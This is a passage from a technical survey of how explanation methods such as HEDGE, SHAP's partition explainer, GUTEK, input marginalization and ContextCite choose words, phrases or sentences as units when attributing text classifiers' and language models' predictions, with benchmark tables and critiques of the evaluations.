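HEDGE comes first in every column, by 0.007 to 0.056, but this test doesn't evaluate its phrases. The ranking uses the single words at the bottom of the hierarchy, and their scores don't depend on where the earlier cuts fell, so random cuts would have produced the same row. The result does show that a classifier's output on one isolated word is a good guide to which words to delete. Leave-one-out, the simplest method, did better than HEDGE when only a small share of words was deleted.

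LIME's very poor results on BERT may reflect the settings more than the method. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022) reports nearly the opposite ranking, in which LIME clearly beat leave-one-out and no other existing method did, including HEDGE.

The cohesion test evaluates phrases by taking the highest-scoring span out of the sentence and putting its words back one by one at random positions. The scattered text contains all the original words, so any change in the output must come from their order. Averaged over 100 scatterings per sentence, the probability of the predicted class fell by 0.124 on SST-2 and 0.103 on IMDB for BERT, by 0.020 and 0.050 for the LSTM, and by 0.016 and 0.012 for the convolutional network. On the LSTM, Chen and colleagues also tested agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), an older method that builds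 phrases up from single words using the network's internals. Scattering ACD's phrases lowered the probability by 0.015 on SST-2 and 0.038 on IMDB.

BERT seems to depend more on word order within these phrases than the other two networks do. It is unclear how much of the 0.124 is due to HEDGE's choice of phrase, because scattering any run of words also breaks up the rest of the sentence. A comparison with randomly chosen runs of the same length would have separated the two effects.

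The size of the drop also varies widely between studies. In *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) reimplemented HEDGE for their own classifiers and measured a drop of 0.033 for BERT on SST-2, about a quarter of the original figure. Their own method scored 0.037.

In the human evaluation, nine crowdworkers saw the top-scoring word or phrase (up to five words) from an IMDB review and guessed the LSTM's prediction. Their guesses matched the prediction in 89% of cases with HEDGE, 85% with LIME, 82% with leave-one-out and 68% with ACD. With only 100 reviews, HEDGE's lead over LIME is too small to be conclusive. Phrases also have an advantage over single words, because readers learn more from "not a bad" than from "bad", although ACD had the same advantage and did worse.

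The match between guesses and predictions fell to 75% with BERT, even though BERT was the most accurate of the three classifiers. Chen and colleagues suggest a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Another possible explanation is that BERT combines evidence from across the review, in which case no five-word phrase could convey the reason for its prediction.

### Interactions that oppose the prediction

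HEDGE cuts the text where the interaction is lowest, and a strongly negative interaction is lower than zero. If it explains a positive verdict on "good plot, not good acting", the interaction between "not" and "good" is −2 instead of +2, so the first cut separates "good plot, not" from "good acting". Whether HEDGE keeps a negation intact therefore depends on whether the negation supports the predicted class.

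Redundant words cause the same problem. If either "awful" or "terrible" alone is enough for a negative prediction, their interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so HEDGE separates them early.

Zhang and colleagues showed how large this effect can be. They built 2,048 artificial models with 11 on-off inputs divided into groups. Half of the models return 1 if every input in at least one group is on. The other half return 1 if at least one input in every group is on. HEDGE recovered 99.8% of the groups in the first half and none in the second.

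Their own method recovered 96.6% and 98.9%. It builds phrases upwards, and it measures the interaction in a phrase by comparing the Shapley value of the whole phrase with the values its words have when the phrase's other words are absent. For "not good" in the example, that gives −1 − (0 + 1) = −2. The program then merges the two neighbours A and B with the highest value of

r = |B(A,B)| / ( |B(A,B)| + |B(left,A)| + |B(B,right)| + |φ(A)| + |φ(B)| )

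where B(A,B) is the interaction between A and B, "left" and "right" are the spans next to them, and φ is a span's own Shapley value. The absolute values mean that a strong negative interaction also holds a phrase together. Dropping the sign is not sufficient by itself, though: merging by the absolute value of an ordinary pairwise interaction recovered only 61% of the groups in both halves.

This approach needs many classifier calls. Zhang and colleagues found that the Shapley values became stable only with 1,000 or more samples, and that BERT's values remained less stable than those of the other networks.

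### Scoring a phrase with different words around it

If a program scores "good" while it is still part of "not good", the score already includes the negation, so the reader can't see that "good" is a positive word that "not" has reversed. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, therefore want a phrase's score not to depend on the words around it. They also want it to be able to differ from the sum of its words' scores.

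Their Sampling and Occlusion algorithm (SOC) uses a language model to replace the words near the phrase. For each replacement, it records how much the class score s drops when padding takes the place of the phrase p:

score(p) = (1/K) × Σ [ s(text with replacement k) − s(same text, p padded) ]

With the settings Jin and colleagues chose, SOC replaces ten neighbouring words and draws K = 20 versions, so each phrase takes 40 classifier calls.

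Suppose that, in the acting and plot example, the language model proposes "not" before the second "good" in one version out of ten, and "good" after "not" equally often. The second "good" then scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = +0.8, and "not" scores 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2. The phrase "not good" still scores −1. These scores show that a positive word and a nearly neutral one form a negative phrase, which the leave-one-out scores of −1 and −2 do not show. However, +0.8 describes how the classifier usually treats "good" rather than the effect of this "good" in this text. Jin and colleagues accept this limitation and class their method with global explanations, which describe a model's general behaviour.

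SOC scores phrases but doesn't determine which phrases to score. For SST-2, Jin and colleagues used the parse trees that come with the dataset. For TACRED, where the task is naming the relation between two people or organisations in a sentence, they built up phrases with ACD's clustering procedure. In one sentence, a related algorithm that uses the LSTM's internals picked out "a sister," followed by a person's name, as the pattern for siblings.

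SST-2 also contains human sentiment ratings for every phrase in its parse trees, so Jin and colleagues could correlate these ratings with the phrase scores.

| Phrase score | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| SOC | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Phrase padded in its original context | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Classifier's output on the phrase alone | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Gradient-based version of SHAP | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| ACD | 0.37 | 0.19 |

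The method in the third row is similar to HEDGE's span score. It does as well as SOC on the LSTM but clearly worse on BERT. The gradient-based version of SHAP adds up word scores, yet it comes closer to SOC on BERT than any other method in the table, so adding up good word scores may be nearly enough for most phrases.

These correlations measure agreement with people and reflect fidelity only indirectly, because a faithful score will disagree with the human rating wherever BERT gets a phrase wrong. In a separate study, people ranked explanations of BERT's predictions by how much each would make them trust the model, and they ranked SOC significantly above ACD and the gradient-based SHAP. Trust is an even weaker sign of fidelity, since a misleading explanation can also lead people to trust the model.

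### SHAP's tree of tokens and Owen values

SHAP also explains text with groups of neighbouring tokens. SHAP's *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification* shows that the library uses its partition explainer by default for a sentiment classifier. This explainer arranges the tokens in a tree and calculates Owen values, a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups.

The debugging notes *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记* trace how versions 0.39 and 0.40 of SHAP build the tree. The program scores pairs of neighbouring groups of tokens, merges the highest-scoring pair, and repeats. The score depends only on the tokens in the two groups and a list of special tokens. SHAP's text clusters therefore come from a fixed rule that roughly follows sentence structure, not from the classifier or a parser.

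For "What a great movie! if you have no taste.", the program joins "What a", "great movie", "if you" and "have no", and then adds "taste" to "have no". A parser would have joined "no taste" first.

To calculate the Owen values, the program starts with the whole text and works down the tree. It divides each cluster's credit between its two halves A and B. The credit of A is its average effect with B absent and with B present:

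credit(A) = ½ × [ f(C with A) − f(C) ] + ½ × [ f(C with A and B) − f(C with B) ]

where C is whatever else stays in the text. The program then divides A in the same way, once with B absent and once with B present. Each level of the tree therefore needs four times as many comparisons as the level above, and on a balanced tree the total grows with the square of the number of tokens, as SHAP's documentation states. With a perfectly balanced tree, the sample review's 16 tokens would need 172 calls instead of 65,536.

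The token scores in a cluster always add up to the score of the whole cluster. This would solve the problem with "not unwatchable" in the previous section. If the tree joins the three pieces of "unwatchable" before it adds "not", their Owen values sum to the word's direct score of −0.10.

Such credit can hide opposite effects, as the movie sentence shows. The classifier, a small relative of BERT, gives the sentence a 0.9998 probability of being positive despite its sarcasm. On the log-odds scale, "if you have no taste." gets a credit of −1.00, which is the average of two effects. The clause lowers the log-odds by 2.34 when it is the only text, but raises them by 0.33 when it follows "What a great movie!", as it does in the full sentence. A reader who saw only the credit could wrongly conclude that the clause counted against the positive prediction.

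The program also stops when it reaches a limit on classifier calls. A full calculation on this tree would take nearly 500 calls, and the default limit in these versions was about half that. The program therefore never divided the clause further, and it gave each of the five words and the full stop an equal share of −0.17. "Great" and "movie" also got the same score, 3.89. According to SHAP's *Partition explainer*, leaving credit on whole clusters works well for text. This is true only if the reader knows where the clusters are, because otherwise "if" appears to matter as much as "taste".

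### Phrases from the classifier compared with phrases from a parser

An interaction inside a unit causes no error in a linear surrogate, as the example "not good" showed in the first section. In theory, phrases found from the classifier's behaviour should therefore give higher fidelity than grammatical phrases if their boundaries are chosen to cross few interactions, unless the classifier's interactions follow the grammar anyway.

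Zhang and colleagues compared the trees that their method extracted from each classifier with a parser's output, using a score that reaches 100 for identical trees. The table also gives scores for random trees and for a "right-branching" tree, which splits off the first word, then the next, and so on.

| Task | BERT | LSTM | Convolutional | Random tree | Right-branching tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
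| SST-2 (sentiment) | 17.7 | 29.1 | 11.7 | 16.3 | 47.4 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 36.1 | 12.7 | 15.2 | 15.1 | 60.5 |

On sentiment, BERT's tree matches the grammar barely better than a random tree. It matches better when BERT's task is to judge grammar, as expected if the classifier combines words as its task requires. Errors in estimating the interactions probably also lower the match, especially for BERT.

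The resulting phrases can look odd, and a reader may take them for mistakes in the explanation. HEDGE's most important phrase in "a waste of good performance" is "waste of good", which crosses a grammatical boundary. Zhang and colleagues' method joined "inconsistent" with "emotional" in a review where a parser would presumably join "wildly" with "inconsistent", and some of their other networks produced fragments such as "vacation in".

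However, splitting a sentence by grammar can hide how one word changes the effect of another. A parser would divide the first example into "a waste" and "of good performance". The second phrase sounds like praise, and its score alone would not show that "waste" had reversed the effect of "good".

Parser-based methods have not been shown to make up for this with better explanations. *LS-Tree* (Chen, 2019) used parse trees to calculate the importance of words and the interactions between neighbouring branches. *GrammarSHAP* (Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues, 2022) treated each grammatical phrase as one unit in KernelSHAP and replaced removed phrases with mask tokens. On 20 reviews, GrammarSHAP took an average of 183 seconds per explanation, compared with 2 seconds for SHAP's partition explainer and almost an hour for computing and adding up KernelSHAP's word scores.

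Mosca and colleagues judged the partition explainer too coarse because it missed differences within sentences. They based this on a few examples and acknowledged that a quantitative test is still needed. The coarseness may come from the limit on calls rather than from the tree, in which case raising the limit would help.

*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* comes closer to testing phrases found from the classifier's behaviour. It merged words into groups in three ways: at random, by the strongest interaction between neighbours, and by the strongest interaction anywhere in the text. Both interaction-based versions clearly beat random merging. The version that could merge words anywhere in the text was the most faithful on every dataset, presumably because it can join words like "not" and "good" in "not at all good". Zhang and colleagues' results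 suggest that restricting merges to neighbours is less harmful for BERT. In the first five merges on SST-2, a non-adjacent pair had the stronger interaction in at most 3% of cases.

Neither study included a parser's phrases in the same test, so the evidence supports the claim that phrases chosen by the classifier's behaviour are better than random ones, but not that they are better than a parser's. Jin and colleagues' correlations can't be used for that comparison either, because the human ratings exist only for phrases in the parse trees. A fair comparison would use each method to divide the same texts into the same number of phrases, apply one scoring rule and one removal operator, and measure the surrogate's errors. The number of phrases must match because fewer, larger units leave fewer boundaries for interactions to cross.

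Recent work mostly uses a single source of phrases. *SCAR* (2025) uses a parser and SHAP's Owen values to divide a reward among the parts of a language model's answer during training. It lets the user choose between tokens and phrases. MExGen, a method for long documents, also takes its phrases from a parser.

Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, choose phrases by hand, using knowledge of finance. They compare a sentence reporting strong earnings for this quarter with a neutral one about a "financial statement for this year". FinBERT, a version of BERT for financial text, scores them 0.94 and −0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. The Shapley values divide the difference of 0.98 into 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter". Using phrases also makes removal easier, because a whole phrase can be replaced with a neutral one that fits the sentence. But someone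 has to write a suitable replacement for every phrase, which is practical for a few sentences but not for thousands.

A user can also start with a parser's phrases and let the classifier correct them. For two neighbouring phrases A and B, the check is

u(full text) − u(without A) − u(without B) + u(without both)

The sample review's five phrases have four boundaries, so this takes ten calls: one for the full text, five for the single phrases and four for the pairs. If the result for a boundary is close to zero, the boundary can stay. If it is large compared with the phrases' own scores, the two phrases belong in one unit, even if the parser separated them. In "good plot, not good acting", the boundary after "plot" gives 0, and a boundary between "not" and "good" would give −2.

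## Whole sentences as units: the GUTEK experiments

Sentences are easier to find than phrases because punctuation marks most of their boundaries, so a short program can split a text into sentences without a parser or calls to the classifier. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) argues that sentences are also better units to remove than words when the classifier is a transformer. Its method, GUTEK, splits the text into sentences, creates altered texts by removing as few sentences as possible, and fits a linear surrogate model to the classifier's outputs, using the coefficients as sentence scores.

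GUTEK starts with texts that lack one sentence, goes on to texts that lack two, and stops at a set number of classifier calls, rather than drawing its altered texts at random. A passage of five sentences has five single removals and ten pairs, so ten calls cover all the single removals and about half of the pairs. These texts are all close to the original, so Rychener and colleagues leave out LIME's distance weights and weight every text equally in the regression.

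If the regression used only the original text and the single removals, it would fit perfectly and return the leave-one-out scores. Removing sentences in pairs can also reveal redundant ones, such as two that state the same fact. If the regression uses all 32 subsets of a five-sentence passage, a sentence's score is its average effect over the 16 combinations of the other four.

### How far a removal takes a text from normal writing

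Rychener and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary classifier that correctly judges the sentiment of any natural text but gives the opposite answer when the text has no verb. A program that removes words will sometimes delete "was" from "The food was nice" and record a reversal that no real review would cause.

To measure the distribution shift, they took 10,000 Wikipedia passages and made two altered versions of each. One lacked a random sentence, and the other lacked the same number of words, chosen at random. They then compared BERT's representations of the altered and original passages using the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to turn it into the other:

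W(P, Q) = min over all pairings of the average of ‖x − y‖

The distance was 8.6 after removing words and 4.1 after removing a sentence. These distances have no natural scale, and they may partly reflect lost content, since ordinary passages also differ in content.

A second experiment is easier to interpret. This time, Rychener and colleagues altered texts by removing either five words or one sentence, which averages 27 words in these passages. They then trained a random forest as a detector to tell original texts from altered ones using only a transformer's representation of each text. The table gives the detector's accuracy on Wikipedia passages, and guessing would be right half the time.

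| Transformer | Five words removed | One sentence removed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| DistilBERT (a smaller BERT) | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| ELECTRA | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| RoBERTa | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The detector recognises texts missing five scattered words more easily than texts missing a whole sentence, even though the sentence contains about five times as much text. RoBERTa is the exception. The detector still recognises many of its texts with a missing sentence, and the detector's accuracy on these rises to 0.76 for Amazon reviews, Reddit comments and *New York Times* articles. Rychener and colleagues leave the cause to later work.

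The experiment doesn't separate the effect of following sentence boundaries from the effect of removing adjacent words. Removing 27 adjacent words starting in the middle of a sentence would leave only one faulty join, while removing five scattered words can damage the text in five places. Part of the advantage may therefore come from removing adjacent words together, as windowed omission does.

A detectable change is also not necessarily harmful. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, measured the harm as lost accuracy. They chose 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and removed the same tokens in five ways, so differences in accuracy between the five came from the removal operator. On SST-2, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower when zeros replaced the tokens' embeddings than when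 a mask symbol replaced the tokens.

Hase and colleagues concede that unfamiliar inputs don't make an explanation false. If deleting a word changes a trained model's output, the deletion caused the change. They object because readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. Training does not determine how the model responds to unfamiliar inputs, so its response depends partly on chance factors such as the random numbers used to initialise the network. Two models trained on the same data could therefore receive different explanations for reasons unrelated to the data.

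The amount of text removed at once matters at least as much as the unit. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy lost when one token is missing with the loss under LIME's sampling, which deletes about half the tokens.

| Dataset | Accuracy on full texts | Points lost, one token deleted | Points lost, LIME's deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film reviews) | 87.8% | 3.5 | 16.4 |
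| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 90.9% | 4.9 | 25.7 |
| MultiRC (questions on passages of about 300 tokens) | 69.1% | 1.1 | 17.9 |

Some of the larger loss is unavoidable, since half a review contains less evidence than a whole one. But a method that removes one word at a time largely avoids the shift while still using words as units. GUTEK removes only one or two sentences from a typical passage, so its texts would probably be more natural than LIME's even if sentences had no advantage as units.

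### QUACKIE: an answer key from question answering

Natural texts are useful only if they lead to better explanations. To test whether they do, the GUTEK study used the benchmark *QUACKIE* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020). It takes its ground truth from question-answering data, so nobody has to judge which parts of a text a classifier ought to use.

The main source is SQuAD 2.0, a collection of Wikipedia passages with questions. One passage describes a Norman army invading the port of Dyrrachium in 1185, and one question asks when the Normans attacked. The dataset records where the answer, "1185", appears in the passage. Other questions have no answer in their passage, and a model has to recognise this.

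Rychener and colleagues turn this into a classification task in which the classifier decides whether the passage answers the question. The explanation method may remove parts of the passage but not of the question. If the classifier correctly returns "answerable", the sentence containing the answer should be the most important one. They evaluate only these cases, because a passage without an answer has no sentence that should rank first, and a wrong prediction may have a different cause.

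They chose the whole sentence rather than only the answer because a classifier may rely on the surrounding words. If a passage states that the capital of France is Paris, the words "capital of France is" show that the question is answerable, while "Paris" alone does not.

The benchmark's two classifiers are a RoBERTa model trained to make the yes-or-no decision and a question-answering model built on ALBERT, whose outputs yield a probability that an answer exists. To check the key, Rychener and colleagues removed the answer sentence from the SQuAD passages. The probability of "answerable" fell by an average of 0.62 for RoBERTa and 0.70 for ALBERT. When they kept only that sentence, it fell by 0.03 and 0.04.

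The answer sentence is therefore nearly always sufficient, but less often necessary. RoBERTa's probabilities are so extreme that each removal changed them by almost 0 or almost 1, so an average change of 0.62 means the prediction stayed the same in about 38% of passages. Some of these passages may contain the answer twice, and in others the classifier may have wrongly accepted the remaining text.

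The main measure is intersection over union, the number of sentences shared by the explanation and the key divided by the number that appear in either. When the explanation and the key each contain one sentence, the measure is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so the average is the percentage of passages in which the top-ranked sentence is correct. The table gives the results on SQuAD. LIME and the gradient method score words or tokens, so each sentence's score is the sum of the scores within it.

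| Method | Samples | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUTEK | 10 | 88.55 | 90.53 |
| LIME, summed | 10 | 37.70 | 38.47 |
| LIME, summed | 100 | 58.04 | 69.90 |
| Gradients, summed | – | 74.74 | 91.12 |
| Random order | – | 24.64 | 25.38 |

On RoBERTa with ten samples, LIME closes 17% of the gap between the random score and a perfect one, while GUTEK closes 85%. With 100 samples, GUTEK's score rises slightly to 91.38. A five-sentence passage has only 32 subsets of sentences, so there is little left to sample.

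GUTEK can find the right sentence even when removing it has little effect. It found the right sentence in 88.55% of passages, but removing that sentence changed RoBERTa's prediction in only about 62%. In at least a quarter of the passages, GUTEK must have ranked the right sentence first because of a tiny change in probability or because of the effect of removing it together with a second sentence.

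### How much of the gap comes from the unit

The benchmark suits GUTEK because its answer key consists of sentences. A method that scores words has to estimate about 138 numbers for an average passage to answer a question with five possible answers. Summing the word scores in each sentence then combines the errors of about 27 coefficients.

With ten samples and 138 coefficients, ordinary least squares would have infinitely many perfect solutions. The benchmark's version of LIME therefore uses a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, and which words keep nonzero coefficients depends heavily on chance. GUTEK has about six coefficients to fit, including the constant, so ten samples are enough. A linear surrogate doesn't need samples of every possible altered text, and about 139 well-chosen ones could fit a coefficient for every word. Rychener and colleagues nevertheless present the difference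 between sentences and words as one of coverage, since 20 samples cover 58% of the possible altered texts for an average passage with sentences and almost none with words.

They didn't run LIME with its default of 5,000 samples because they estimated it would take close to 200 days on one graphics processor. They report in a footnote that GUTEK also beat LIME with 1,000 samples on a random subset of passages, but they don't give the scores. A shortage of samples therefore doesn't explain the whole gap.

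The remaining gap could still come from the sampling, because LIME and GUTEK differ in how much they remove at once as well as in what they remove. Suppose a classifier needs five particular words to recognise the answer. Under the sampling rule of LIME's original package, only about one altered text in six keeps all five, so most samples show only that a badly damaged passage isn't answerable. When GUTEK removes one sentence at a time from a five-sentence passage, four of the five altered texts keep the answer sentence intact.

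The gradient method provides the clearest evidence that scoring individual words and summing the results can also work well on this benchmark. It uses the network's internals to calculate how sensitive the output is to each token, without removing anything. On ALBERT it scores 91.12, slightly above GUTEK. On RoBERTa it scores 14 points below GUTEK, so it isn't a dependable substitute even when the internals are available.

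Results on longer texts also suggest that the number of samples per unit matters. The Reddit passages average nearly nine sentences, so ten samples cover little more than removing each sentence once on its own. On RoBERTa, GUTEK's Reddit score rises from 71.62 with ten samples to 80.62 with 100, a larger gain than on SQuAD. The answer key is also less reliable on Reddit, where keeping only the answer sentence lowers RoBERTa's probability by 0.18.

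With few classifier calls, removing whole sentences succeeds far more often than adding up LIME's word scores at finding the sentence a transformer relies on. Removing a sentence also leaves a more natural text than removing a few scattered words, at least for three of the four transformers. The experiments don't show that word scores are unfaithful in general, or that sentences would keep their lead if both units used the same sampling. Two further runs would help separate the causes: one applying LIME's random sampling to sentences, and one removing single words and summing their scores, which would take about 138 calls per passage.

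The benchmark also does not test whether GUTEK can identify the evidence inside a sentence. In a negative film review, both GUTEK and LIME identified "worst" as important, and the full sentence also showed that the reviewer meant the worst villain, not the worst screenplay. But the classifier was a random forest on TF-IDF values, which ignores word order and does not connect "worst" with "villain", so the sentence gives the reader context that the classifier never used.

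Rychener and colleagues suggest that words may be better units than sentences for tweets, and that paragraphs may suit very long texts whose sentences depend strongly on each other.

### Filling the gaps with a language model

The main rival remedy keeps words as units and makes the altered texts more natural by filling the gaps. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, replace a word with every plausible alternative and average the classifier's outputs, giving likelier words more weight:

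u(text without i) = Σ P(w | other words) × u(text with w in place of i)

BERT supplies the probabilities P. Its vocabulary has over 30,000 entries, so the program skips any candidate with a probability below 0.00001.

A classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers this to 0.890, which makes the comma look important. Replacing it with "not" lowers the probability to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002 in that position, so it lowers the average weighted by BERT's probabilities by about 0.001.

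Kim and colleagues tested the method by replacing each sentence's highest-scoring words with words from BERT, up to 20% of the text, and recording how quickly the classifier's probability fell. The method did better than leave-one-out scores based on padding or an unknown-word symbol.

Pham and colleagues found that this test favours input marginalization because both use BERT to replace words. They reproduced the result and added a version of leave-one-out that deletes the word. The measure is the average height of the probability curve, so lower is better. When BERT replaced the top words, input marginalization scored 0.492 and deletion scored 0.507. When the test deleted the top words instead, deletion did better, scoring 0.424 to input marginalization's 0.473. QUACKIE avoids the most direct form of this bias because its answer key comes from the recorded answers, although it uses whole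 sentences as units, as GUTEK does.

The more serious problem concerns predictable words. If BERT gives the original word a probability of q, that share of the average is just the original output. On the probability scale, the word's score is therefore

a(i) = (1 − q) × [u(original text) − average output with the other candidates]

In a sentence about people preparing "hot air balloons", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the word's score can't exceed 0.0003, however much the word affects the classifier's output. Pham and colleagues found that BERT's top prediction was the original word in 49% of cases on SST, 60% on e-SNLI and 65% on MultiRC, with an average probability above 0.8. The scores of words like "hot" stayed near zero even when they randomised the classifier's final layer.

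Users of an explanation usually want to know which words the classifier reacts to, and these zeros are misleading for that purpose. They are defensible if the score is meant to measure added information, since "hot" adds almost none when the other words already imply it. Scores move closer to zero as the text gets longer, because more context makes each word easier to guess. On MultiRC, the average size of a score was 0.02 with input marginalization and 0.09 with deletion.

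Filling gaps was more useful in LIME, whose altered texts are much more damaged. Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill every gap with the most likely word. They then removed the highest-scoring words from the SST-2 data, retrained the classifier, and measured its accuracy. Lower accuracy means the explanation found more of the useful words.

| Words removed before retraining | LIME with deletion | LIME with BERT filling | Random words |
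|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.5% | 74.0% | 89.2% |
| 20% | 75.3% | 72.2% | 87.8% |
| 30% | 77.5% | 70.8% | 85.6% |

The improvement also appeared when the test replaced words instead of deleting them. It did not appear in a comparison with words people had marked as important, where LIME with deletion was slightly better. Retraining is probably the more relevant test, because human highlights need not match what the classifier uses. But retraining evaluates explanations across a whole dataset, with a new classifier each time, so it can't confirm any single explanation.

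Pham and colleagues suggest that filling might work better for phrases than for single words, since removing several adjacent words has a larger effect. A longer gap is also harder to guess, which would reduce the problem with predictable words. However, ten candidates for each of 27 words would give 10^27 possible sentences, so a program has to sample a few complete replacements. *CELL your Model* (2024) combines larger units with filling to explain language models' responses. It splits a prompt into pieces, masks some of them, and has another model write replacements, which can be several words long if that model is BART or T5.

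Another remedy, from Hase and colleagues, is to change the classifier instead of the altered texts. During training, they add a second copy of every example, with the same label but most of its tokens removed. This lowered accuracy on normal texts by an average of only 0.7 points over six datasets and raised accuracy on altered texts by up to 22.9 points. The differences between removal operators almost disappeared. However, this works only for people who can train the classifier, and the explanation then describes the retrained model, not the original.

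### Newer fillers

Larger language models can fill many gaps at once with fluent text. *LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) extends LIME with altered texts written by such a model. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object that free paraphrasing changes syntax, tone and vocabulary together, so a surrogate can't separate their effects. Their method uses presence vectors to specify which words must stay unchanged, and the language model writes one text for each vector. Half of the 20 texts should keep the predicted label, and half should push the classifier towards a different one.

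The GUTEK experiments compared the scores with human highlights on 150 short texts. They measured agreement as the probability that a highlighted word ranks above an unhighlighted one, so random scores would give 0.5 on average.

| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain (toxic posts) | CoLA (ungrammatical sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

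Mihaila and colleagues attribute LIME's low scores to its broken texts, but noise alone should give a score near 0.5, not the 0.255 LIME gets on CoLA. Reversing LIME's rankings would give 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, both better than LIME-LLM. A likely explanation is that LIME's word scores described a different class from the one people had highlighted. The SST-2 comparison is less suspicious because LIME is at chance level there.

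The language model that fills the masks can also influence the explanation. The method tends to mask strong sentiment words, which the language model then replaces with words that favour the opposite label, so the resulting score partly measures the effect of adding an opposite word. Evaluation against human highlights rewards this, because people and language models tend to agree on which words express sentiment, whether or not the classifier uses them. On SST-2, with the same classifier, the score was 0.681 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled the masks and 0.578 when GPT-4.1 did. Mihaila and colleagues did not test the method on long texts.

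### Sentence removal with random sampling

Later work on sentences mostly explains language models' responses instead of classifications. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) uses sentences because a sentence is the smallest unit that expresses a complete thought, whereas a single token is ambiguous. The method trains a separate network on a model's prompts and responses to predict which prompt sentences influenced a given part of the response. Once trained, the network needs no further calls to the model. Masked prompts can cause a distribution shift, so the training can include a correction that queries the model with shortened prompts, though the paper's experiments show that the correction is optional on standard benchmarks.

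*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the missing comparison because it removes sentences at random. Each sentence of the source text has an even chance of being removed, so about half the text is missing, as with LIME. The surrogate predicts the log-odds of the original response and is fitted with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. In one example, 32 altered texts were enough to explain a response based on 98 sentences, because only two sentences mattered much.

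The surrogate predicted the effect of new random removals well on several datasets, so sentences can work as units without GUTEK's cautious sampling. In a separate test, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid a malicious instruction in the source text, and the method ranked it the most influential part more than 95% of the time.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried single words as units, on 1,000 reading-comprehension examples from the DROP dataset. The word scores still matched or beat those of the other methods they tested, but predicted the effect of random removals less accurately than sentence scores had on other datasets. The researchers suggest two reasons. A response may depend on many words but only a few sentences, so with words the penalty helps less and the method needs more samples. Words may also depend on each other more strongly than sentences do, which would make a linear surrogate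 less accurate.

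## Token and sentence explanations compared for stability and with readers

An explanation with ten sentence scores requires far fewer estimates than one with 300 token scores, so it should change less when someone repeats the calculation. It may also be easier to read. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues tested both ideas on transformer classifiers.

They trained BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each on three tasks, making 12 combinations. The first task is to classify IMDB film reviews, which average 232 words in 10 sentences, as positive or negative. The second is to sort medical abstracts, which average 184 words in 8 sentences, into five groups of conditions. The third is to decide whether a Wikipedia article has a promotional or a neutral tone. These articles average 117 sentences, but the classifiers accept at most 512 tokens, so they probably process only about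 the first 20 sentences.

SHAP estimated Shapley values twice for each text, once with tokens as units and once with sentences. To remove a unit, the program replaced its tokens with the unknown-word symbol. For a text with M units it used 2M + 2,048 altered texts.

### Retrained classifiers, untrained classifiers and repeated runs

For the retraining test, Zafar and colleagues trained each classifier twice on the same data, changing only the random initialization. They explained both versions' predictions on the same texts and compared the top quarter of the units in each ranking. J is the overlap between these two lists, measured by intersection over union as in QUACKIE.

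On film reviews and Wikipedia articles, the two versions gave the same prediction at least 96% of the time, so similar explanations seem desirable.

The untrained-model test compares explanations of a trained classifier with explanations of a copy whose final layers contain random numbers. Here low overlap is better, because an explanation that hardly changes between the two probably depends little on what those layers learned.

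The last test measures sampling noise. SHAP explained each text ten times with the same classifier, and the result is the median overlap between all pairs of runs.

The table gives the median difference in overlap (sentences minus tokens), in percentage points. Sentences do better when the number is positive in the retraining and repeated-run tests, and when it is negative in the untrained-model test.

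| Test and texts | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT | DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Retraining** | | | | |
| Film reviews | +20 | +5 | +14 | +22 |
| Medical abstracts | +15 | +11 | +9 | +17 |
| Wikipedia articles | −25 | −19 | −25 | −4 |
| **Untrained model** | | | | |
| Film reviews | −17 | +14 | −16 | −11 |
| Medical abstracts | −5 | +2 | −14 | −17 |
| Wikipedia articles | −23 | −16 | −44 | −6 |
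| **Ten runs, trained model** | | | | |
| Film reviews | +62 | +67 | +65 | +64 |
| Medical abstracts | +65 | +25 | +63 | +63 |
| Wikipedia articles | +12 | +35 | +36 | +36 |

Sentence explanations did better than token explanations in 8 of the 12 retraining comparisons, 10 of the 12 with an untrained model and all 12 with repeated runs. On Wikipedia articles, however, token explanations were more stable under retraining with every classifier.

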